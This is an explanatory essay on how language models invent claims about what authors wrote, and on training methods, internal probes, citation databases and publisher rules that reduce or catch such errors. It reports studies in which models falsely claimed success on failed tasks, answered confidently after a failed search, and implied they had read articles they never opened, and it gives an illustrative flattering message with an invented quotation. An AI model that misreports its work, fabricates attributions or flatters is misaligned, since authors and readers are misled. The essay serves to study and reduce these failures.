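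A model can answer and state how likely it is to be right, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues train models to do this by subtracting the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions of rain, from the usual reward for correctness. If the model states a confidence of *q*, it loses (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong.

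A model does best under this rule when it reports its confidence honestly. Suppose its guess about the historian's thesis has a 20% chance of being right. If it reports 90% confidence, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. If it reports 20%, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, the lowest possible for that guess.

The rule also rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The calibrated but undiscriminating model described earlier, which claims 60% confidence in every answer, would lose 0.24 per answer on average. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would lose nothing. But a model can only learn to use signs of its own ignorance that it can detect, and Yona and colleagues found those signs to be weak.

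However, the model still guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a guess that honestly states its probability *p* of being right earns p² on average after the Brier penalty, and p² is never negative. The historian would still get an invented thesis attributed to her, with a warning that it is probably wrong. That is an improvement if she reads the warning, but a third party who copies the thesis into a literature review can easily leave the warning out.

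Stating confidence as a number can also sound absurd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". They mention that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. Asking the historian "Could you paste in the article?" would work best.

### Training a model to admit an error afterwards

Several authors in the case reports challenged the chatbot and got an apology, followed by another invention. Training might at least make the apology reliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit when it had given a false answer. They wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Every question appeared twice in the training data, once with each answer, which made 770 examples. In each example, the user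 then asked whether the previous response was true, and the model's reply began with "Yes" or "No" accordingly, so half the examples were admissions.

The paper's main test was whether the model would reveal secret instructions, and the training made it far more forthcoming. This suggests that a habit of admitting simple mistakes can spread to quite different situations. It is harder to predict whether the habit would spread to invented claims about an article. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia has probably learned the right one, so it can recognise its mistake when asked, but it may have nothing to check an invented version of the historian's thesis against. It could more easily admit that it had never opened the article, because the conversation shows whether it did.

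In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether such honesty lasts when later training rewards only success. They began with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to report its failures. They then trained it on their main task, an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target, using a reward that ignored those reports. They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

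All 20 versions solved the puzzle at similar rates, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average, 63%, was close to the starting model's 68%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen little change. When a model didn't admit a failure, it either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These versions falsely claimed success in 9–28% of their failures, and 19 versions of a larger model did so in 2–59%.

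Small random differences during training can greatly change how often a model admits its failures. The researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices it made when generating answers. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most of the others were much narrower.

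The likely reason is that the reward didn't specify when to admit failure. The researchers saw the same instability with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", which some versions came to use in 90% of replies and others never used. When they trained the model to use the phrase only after a particular marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end. By analogy, developers might get more reliable results from a rule tied to something visible, such as "if the text of the work is not in the conversation, say so", than from a general reward for candour, though nobody has tested that rule in this way.

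Evidence of failure was not enough to make the models admit it consistently. In one test, Feng and colleagues inserted a message stating that a checker had found the attempt incorrect. This made admissions no more consistent than inserting a paragraph break did. Giving the model the first few words of a report had a larger effect. The result for the checker message fits the logs Guo and colleagues collected, in which a confident answer directly follows "No results found!"

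Feng and colleagues made the models more consistent by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts. The small models then solved fewer puzzles, although the larger ones solved slightly more. These were all open models working on tasks with checkable answers, so the figures don't measure how often a commercial chatbot admits that it hasn't read something. They are still a good reason to test each new version, because an author's good experience with one may not carry over to the next.

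### From short answers to a whole article

Most of this research scores short answers. *KARL* and *To Answer or to Abstain* both compare each response with a single correct answer. A description of an article contains many claims and has no single correct version, so success on short questions is weak evidence that a model will be careful in a long description.

Suppose a model's summary of an article makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The summary then has only a 35% chance of containing no errors. If one error makes the whole summary wrong, as in Kalai and colleagues' definition, then under the penalty rule with a 75% threshold the model should decline to summarise the article, even though nine of its ten claims would probably be true. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, since every claim is above the threshold. It would also teach the model to drop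 its weakest claims and keep the rest.

But scoring claims separately rewards padding. A model can earn points for saying that a work of history "draws on archival records", and it can praise the author's nuanced handling of them without risking a penalty. The grader would have to give credit only for claims specific enough to be wrong. Otherwise training would replace invented arguments with the empty praise that authors already get.

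Hedging creates a similar problem, because a model that adds "may" to every sentence can avoid most penalties without showing the reader which sentences to doubt. A useful hedge separates what the model knows from what it is guessing, for instance by stating that it recognises the title and the journal but not the argument.

The training may also make the model withhold good answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. For little-known authors the loss may be small, since models get so much of their work wrong anyway. Readers of well-known authors would lose more. A developer could limit the loss by training the model to decline only when it lacks the text, and to ask for it.

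Training also requires someone to grade thousands of claims. A computer can check the name of a capital city by matching words. To check a claim about an article's argument, the grader needs the article and has to understand it, and the automatic graders tested on short stories and novels were much too generous. If the grader accepts an invented argument as faithful, training will reward the invention. Grading is probably the biggest practical obstacle to training models on what people wrote.

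### What developers say they want

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The chatbot in the historian's case failed on all three counts, because it had only the article's title but implied that it had read the article and expressed no doubt.

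Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

A version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 gave detailed advice on uncertainty, though some of the wording may have changed since. It ranked outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
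5. a confident wrong answer

This order agrees with the penalty rule that a wrong answer is worse than none. But someone still has to choose the points for each outcome before training, because when a model should guess depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. If the steps are equal (2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points), hedging is never the best choice. The model should answer confidently whenever it is more than 50% sure and otherwise stay silent. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points instead of 2, the model should hedge when it is between 50% and 83% sure.

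Other passages cover situations close to an author's. In one example, a user held up a printed page with glare on it, and the model was supposed to explain that it had trouble reading the text and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. The same version instructed the model to omit inessential details it was unsure of, which would have removed the mention of the paupers' letters. It also stated that the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question, so "my article" and "this article" should get the same account. For users who want criticism of their work, it instructed the model to act as a "firm sounding board".

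The advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest level, which context could override without anyone saying so. The rule against lying was stronger, and only an explicit instruction could override it. So an author who only seemed to want a compliment would not have given the model permission to pretend it had read her book.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. In the version released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue, but on this point the two companies ask for nearly the same behaviour.

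Neither document shows how the models behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which covers honesty and factuality among many other things. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the strengths that these cheaper models inherit from GPT-6 Astra. But a general factuality score may not reveal much about how a model handles obscure articles, since a model can raise its score by learning more about popular subjects.

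Anthropic's system cards give more relevant detail, including the test with prompts that refer to a missing file. They also show that progress isn't steady. Claude Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net score than Mythos 5 because it declined to answer less often. The drop would have been larger with a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1.

### An experiment with authors

None of the training methods described above specifically targets claims about what an identifiable person wrote. The closest tests don't fully address such claims either. PersonQA tests models on facts about people, and Zhong and colleagues asked who wrote a paper, not what its argument was. Naboulsi counted real works cited for claims they don't support, but didn't consult the people who wrote them.

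An experiment could fill this gap by having authors grade accounts of their own articles. Researchers might recruit 600 authors, each with one article, and divide them into six bands of 100 by how often others have cited the article. They would ask a model what each article argues and what evidence it uses, under four conditions:

| | User says "I wrote this article" | User doesn't say who wrote it |
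|---|---|---|
| **Title, author and year only** | Does the model invent more for an author? | How often does it invent an argument? |
| **Full text supplied** | Does it flatter or distort the text for an author? | How often does it misread the text? |

Every prompt should include the author's name, so that the two columns differ only in whether the user claims to have written the article.

The researchers would run all four conditions on the same open model before and after abstention training, using different authors for training and testing. Because Feng and colleagues found large differences between training runs, the researchers should train at least five versions. To keep the work manageable, each author could grade eight accounts, four from the original model and four from one trained version chosen at random.

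Authors would mark each claim as supported by the article, contradicted by it, absent from it, or open to interpretation, with the article in front of them. They shouldn't know which condition an account came from, so researchers would have to change "your article" to "the article" and remove the compliments, which would be counted separately. A second reader could check a sample of the marks to see whether authors reject fair criticism. A few summaries written by people would provide the comparison that the earlier studies lacked.

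The researchers should report how many false claims the training removed and how many true ones it also removed. Successful training would make the model decline more often when it has only the title of an obscure article, and about as often as before when it has the text or the article is famous. If the model also declined more often with the full text in front of it, the training would have made it more cautious in general rather than better at recognising what it doesn't know. If telling the model "I wrote this article" increased false claims only when the text was missing, that would be the first direct evidence that a model invents more because the author is asking.

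With 600 articles, the experiment could probably detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of accounts containing a false claim. Within a single band of 100 articles, it could detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it might miss a modest improvement confined to the least-cited authors. Those authors have the most to gain from a model that declines to answer, so it would make sense to recruit more of them.

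## Checks on an attribution before the author reads it

The company that runs a model can check its claims before the author sees them, even if training never makes the model reliably produce the answer "I don't know". Some checks need only the model, and others need a database of publications. Reliably catching a reversed thesis also requires the text of the work.

### Asking the model again

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times in separate conversations and compare the answers. A model usually repeats a fact it has learned, but its guesses tend to vary, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

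Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied this idea to references. They asked six models of the time, including GPT-4, for five titles on each of 200 computing topics. An exact search on Bing found nothing for 47% of GPT-4's titles. The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

- The direct question was whether the work exists. They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as a score.
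- The indirect question was who wrote the work. They asked it three times and had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.

The indirect question borrows from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions instead of a yes or no. A model that tends to agree can easily answer "yes" each time it is asked whether an invented paper exists, but it is less likely to give the same invented authors each time.

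With the indirect question, a real title from GPT-4 scored higher than an invented one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best wording of the direct question did about as well, at 89%. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both questions worked best for every model. Neither question helped much with the three models that invented the most titles.

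Some invented references passed the check because their titles suggested an author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

The opposite error, flagging a real work as suspect, is a bigger problem for little-known authors. The check flags a work if the model can't name its authors consistently, and Zhong and colleagues found that models could almost never identify who wrote little-cited papers. "The Empty Ledger" is real but would probably fail the check. The 2023 test would have understated this problem, because its real titles were ones the models had produced themselves.

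Comparing answers still helps with newer models. In the experiment described earlier, it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors, but the rest remained because the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A standard measure of how much the answers differ in meaning ranked right answers above inconsistent errors 82–92% of the time, but above consistent errors only 36–54% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Sampling more answers may not help much either. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) found that extra samples improved detection for Llama 3.1 but made little difference for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

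A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But two models that have never seen the historian's article could both guess from its title that parishes ran out of money, so their agreement would show only that the title suggests this.

### Reading the model's internal activity

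Researchers can also train a detector, called a probe, on a model's internal activity, using passages in which they have marked the invented details. The probe runs while the model generates text, so it can flag a doubtful name or date as it appears.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. To get training examples, they had Claude look up each of these details on the web. Their best probe for Llama 3.3-70B ranked invented details above genuine ones 90% of the time, compared with 71% for a method based on repeated sampling. When they set it to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, it caught 72% of the invented ones. At that setting, in a reply with 20 genuine details and five invented ones, it would wrongly flag about two genuine details and miss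 one or two invented ones.

The researchers do not consider this reliable enough for everyday products. When they made a model stop answering as soon as the probe flagged a possible error, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels also limit the results, because the method that produced them missed about a fifth of the errors the researchers planted as a test.

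The probes look for invented things, but many false attributions connect real ones, which is a more serious limitation for authors. Norfolk, poor relief and the 1590s all exist. The error is in claiming that "relief collapsed in the 1590s" and in crediting that claim to the historian. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that even the parts of a single reference may need separate detectors. Their best probes scored 0.935 for author names and 0.888 for titles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one part of a reference scored only 0.46–0.59 on the others. Obeso and colleagues' probes generalized better, detecting even wrong answers in mathematics, perhaps because they were trained on many kinds of detail at once. Neither group trained a probe on claims about what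 a work argues.

Outsiders cannot see inside a commercial chatbot, but Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one open model could detect fabrications in another model's text almost as well. A publisher may therefore be able to check a commercial chatbot's message by running an open model with such a probe over it.

### Looking the work up

A database can settle whether a work exists more directly. The software splits a reference into title, authors, year, journal and identifier, searches for a matching record, and compares the details. It needs some tolerance for typing errors. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, the first version of the audit of AI surveys described earlier, scored the similarity of two titles as

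similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other. A score of 85 or more counted as a match. A score from 50 to 85 counted as a real work with a sloppy reference, and anything lower as a work that could not be found.

"The Empty Ledgers" is one edit away from the historian's title, "The Empty Ledger", and scores 94, so it correctly passes. But if a model invented an article called "The Empty Purse", that title would need five edits and score 69, and the software would treat it as a careless reference to the historian's work. A stricter threshold would reject it, but would also reject more careless citations of real works.

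Checking the authors as well as the title helps, but it also produces false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the researchers examined by hand 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the database. The largest group, 229, did not match because the publisher's data differed from the printed paper, which was correct. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references. Even among the 225 with errors in the author list, the usual error was a missing co-author.

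Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from works nobody could find to wrong identifiers.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
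| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

A larger share of these tools' flags would be false alarms on an ordinary paper, because a third of the references in the test were bad and an ordinary paper has proportionally fewer. If 10 references in 1,000 were bad and RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 sound ones. The test used only three documents, so the exact rates are uncertain. RefChecker's developers, Russinovich and colleagues, try to limit false alarms in their audits by searching the web again for any reference the databases cannot resolve.

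Language models used as checkers have the same weakness. The Decoder reports that on the *CiteAudit* benchmark, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many fabricated citations but also flagged nearly half of the real ones. That benchmark is much larger, with 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated references according to *MuninAI* (2026).

*AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate below 0.5% for its AI-based procedure on 1,212 references in published PLOS papers. Those references had already been through peer review, so they were probably tidier than the references in a draft.

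A better approach is to prevent the model from writing references. According to Tay, some academic search tools do this by attaching an identifier to each retrieved passage and having the model put only that identifier in its answer. Ordinary code then confirms that the identifier belongs to a document the search returned and replaces it with the full reference from the database. Tay tested 100 references and reports in his university library's newsletter that such tools almost never invent a source. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain.

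### What arXiv, conferences and journals do

Several organizations tightened their rules on invented references in 2026. In May, the preprint site arXiv announced one-year bans for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Their doubts are reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references had been getting past arXiv's moderators.

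arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and also accepts complaints from readers. That gives authors a way to report a paper that cites work they never wrote. After the year is over, some banned authors will have to get their papers through peer review elsewhere before arXiv accepts them.

Conferences differ in how severe they are:

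- ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Software flagged the references, and senior organizers confirmed that the works did not exist.
- EMNLP, another conference in the field, has every reference scanned by GPTZero, whose announcement warns that one unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the paper's authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.
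- NeurIPS had at least 53 accepted papers with invented references in 2025. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, concluded from the board's statement that its leaders were unsure what to do about them.

Journals also differ in how they handle doubtful references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS was still exploring a screening system. Two former editors of medical journals want any paper with an invented reference retracted, while the integrity researcher David Resnik thinks retraction should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference.

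These rules would help authors such as Ben Williamson, but they would do little about real works cited for the wrong argument. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate citations are the "bigger and more important problem" and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

### Comparing the claim with the text

A quotation is the easiest claim to check against a text. The software searches the work for the exact words, ignoring differences such as curly quotation marks and words split across lines. This would have caught all five quotations that ChatGPT invented and attributed to Daniel Little's book.

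People often skip checking a quotation's wording once they have confirmed that the source exists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* describes lawyers in a New York shipping case who looked up every case an AI program had cited and found them all genuine and relevant. They did not check the wording, and two invented quotations remained through more than eleven rounds of revision.

Exact matching can reject a genuine quotation if the text comes from a poor scan, a translation or a different edition. It also accepts a genuine quotation taken out of context. If a historian quotes a rival to disagree with him, the rival's words will match her article even though the view is not hers. The checker therefore needs to show the surrounding paragraph.

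A paraphrase is harder to check, because there are no exact words to look for. The software usually splits the message into separate claims, finds the passages most relevant to each, and judges whether those passages support it, contradict it or leave it open. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, explain why simpler comparisons fail. Counting shared words penalises synonyms, and measures of similar meaning can give a high score to two sentences on the same subject that state different facts. For example, "parishes gave more than their books record" might score as close to "parishes gave less than their books record", because only one word differs.

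The review found that language models' judgements usually agree best with people's. This makes them the best automatic option, but they can be lenient, as the earlier results on novels and short stories show. A safer check is to have the model quote the passage it relies on, then use exact matching to confirm that the passage exists. A person can then read the paragraph containing it, which is much faster than reading the whole article.

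If a system searches, takes notes and writes in separate steps, the error may have entered at any of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checks each sentence a step produces against everything that step received. If the notes correctly report that churchwardens omitted payments but the final message reports that relief collapsed, the error arose in the writing step. The method also checks that citations stay attached to the right claims between steps.

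### How often real citations are wrong

A working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. Their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on the accuracy of the cited claims. Accuracy also fell when the models searched more, although the links looked as good as before.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested AI-written investment research, could not verify 10–20% of the claims in these reports against the sources they cited. One report said the UK competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but it linked to the authority's page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. In another case, the claim was true but the cited page had apparently never existed.

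Some claims in an answer don't come from any retrieved page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that such claims, which the models may have produced from memory, were less factual than those supported by a cited page. A checker could therefore reasonably start with the sentences that have no source.

Human authors also misreport their sources. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which put the quotation error rate at 14.5%, counting paraphrases as quotations. In most of these errors, the source failed to support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The rate falls within the 10–20% range for investment research and is close to the 15% of answers in which broadcasters found their content significantly misrepresented. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show whether people or models are more accurate,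 but they suggest that human-written text needs this check too.

### When the system opened only part of the work

A claim check can mislead if the system has read only half the article. The missing half might support a claim that the first half does not mention, so the system should report "not found in the part I read". An abstract can confirm the main thesis but seldom shows how an author handled her evidence.

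The system needs to report what it opened, based on the software's log rather than the model's account. A useful log would record the address, whether the page loaded, how much text came back and whether the software cut any of it off. The system should also check that the title and author on the document match the request, since models sometimes substitute a file with a similar name.

A link can load the wrong page. The essayist in *When The Oracle Lies* sent a link that led first to an intermediate page, which a simple log would have recorded as a success. Checking whether the returned text was long enough to be an essay would have exposed the problem. If a check fails, the software can add a fixed sentence such as "I could open only the abstract", so that the disclosure doesn't depend on the model.

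### A message before and after the checks

Suppose an AI system drafts this message to the historian:

> I have been reading your 2017 book *Bread and Vestry*. I also loved your description of the parish account book as "a monument to forgetting" in "The Empty Ledger". That article shows that poor relief in Norfolk collapsed in the 1590s, when parishes ran out of money. Your handling of the archival material is unusually nuanced.

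| Part of the message | What is wrong | What catches it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title | She wrote no such book | A search of library catalogues | Repeated questions, if the title keeps suggesting her name |
| The quotation | The phrase is not in the article | An exact search of the article | A database search, because the article is real |
| The thesis | She did not argue this | A comparison with passages in the article | A probe for invented names and dates |
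| The compliment | The system never read the article | The log of opened files | Every check that looks for a false statement |

If the software deletes everything that fails, almost nothing remains except the title of a real article. Sending that would be pointless, so the system should write a new message based on what it could open. With the full text, it might write:

> In "The Empty Ledger", you argue that churchwardens left many payments to the poor out of their account books. Historians who trust the books therefore underestimate how much the parishes gave.

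If it had only the abstract, and the abstract stated the thesis, it could make the same claim but should add that it had not seen her evidence. With only the title, it might write:

> I could not open "The Empty Ledger", so I don't know what it argues. The title suggests that something is missing from the accounts, but that is a guess. Could you paste in the text?

Even when the message hedges, a quotation that fails an exact search should come out unless a person can find it in the work. "You may have called the account book 'a monument to forgetting'" still attributes a specific phrase to the author, and someone could easily repeat it without the "may". A guess about the work's thesis can stay if the message makes clear that it is a guess.

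### Tests an author can run

An author who receives such a message can't inspect the model or its logs, but she has the text and can ask questions.

She can ask the model for the page on which a claim appears. The answer is quick to check and sometimes impossible, as when ChatGPT cited page 97 of Little's 68-page book. But the claim may be right even if the page number is wrong, since the model may have used a web version without page numbers. Naboulsi also found that models fabricated far more when he asked them for citations. It is better to ask for the sentence that supports the claim, then search for it in the text.

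She can also ask about an article she never wrote, such as "Tithes and Silence", without hinting that it is a trap. If the chatbot praises the article, she knows it will discuss work it hasn't read. If it replies that it can't find the article, she has learned less, because it may recognise the title of her real article and still not know the argument. The research on Claude suggests a model may go wrong in that situation.

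She can also open three new chats, with any memory feature turned off, and ask in each what "The Empty Ledger" argues, because in a single chat the model may repeat its earlier answers. Contradictory answers strongly suggest guessing, but matching answers could all come from the title, so she should ask about something the title doesn't reveal, such as which parishes she studied. These tests follow from the research above, but nobody seems to have measured how well they work for authors.

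### Whether readers notice a hedge

If a doubtful claim stays in the message, its wording affects how much people believe it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of the wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

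A long explanation can weaken the effect of a hedge. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. A detailed paragraph about the historian's use of paupers' letters could therefore remain persuasive even if it begins with "I believe".

Neither experiment involved claims about an author's work, where readers may interpret a hedge differently. "I'm not sure, but she seems to argue that relief collapsed" could sound like a careful reader's interpretation of a difficult article. "I have not read the article" is harder to misunderstand and also makes the reader's next step clear.
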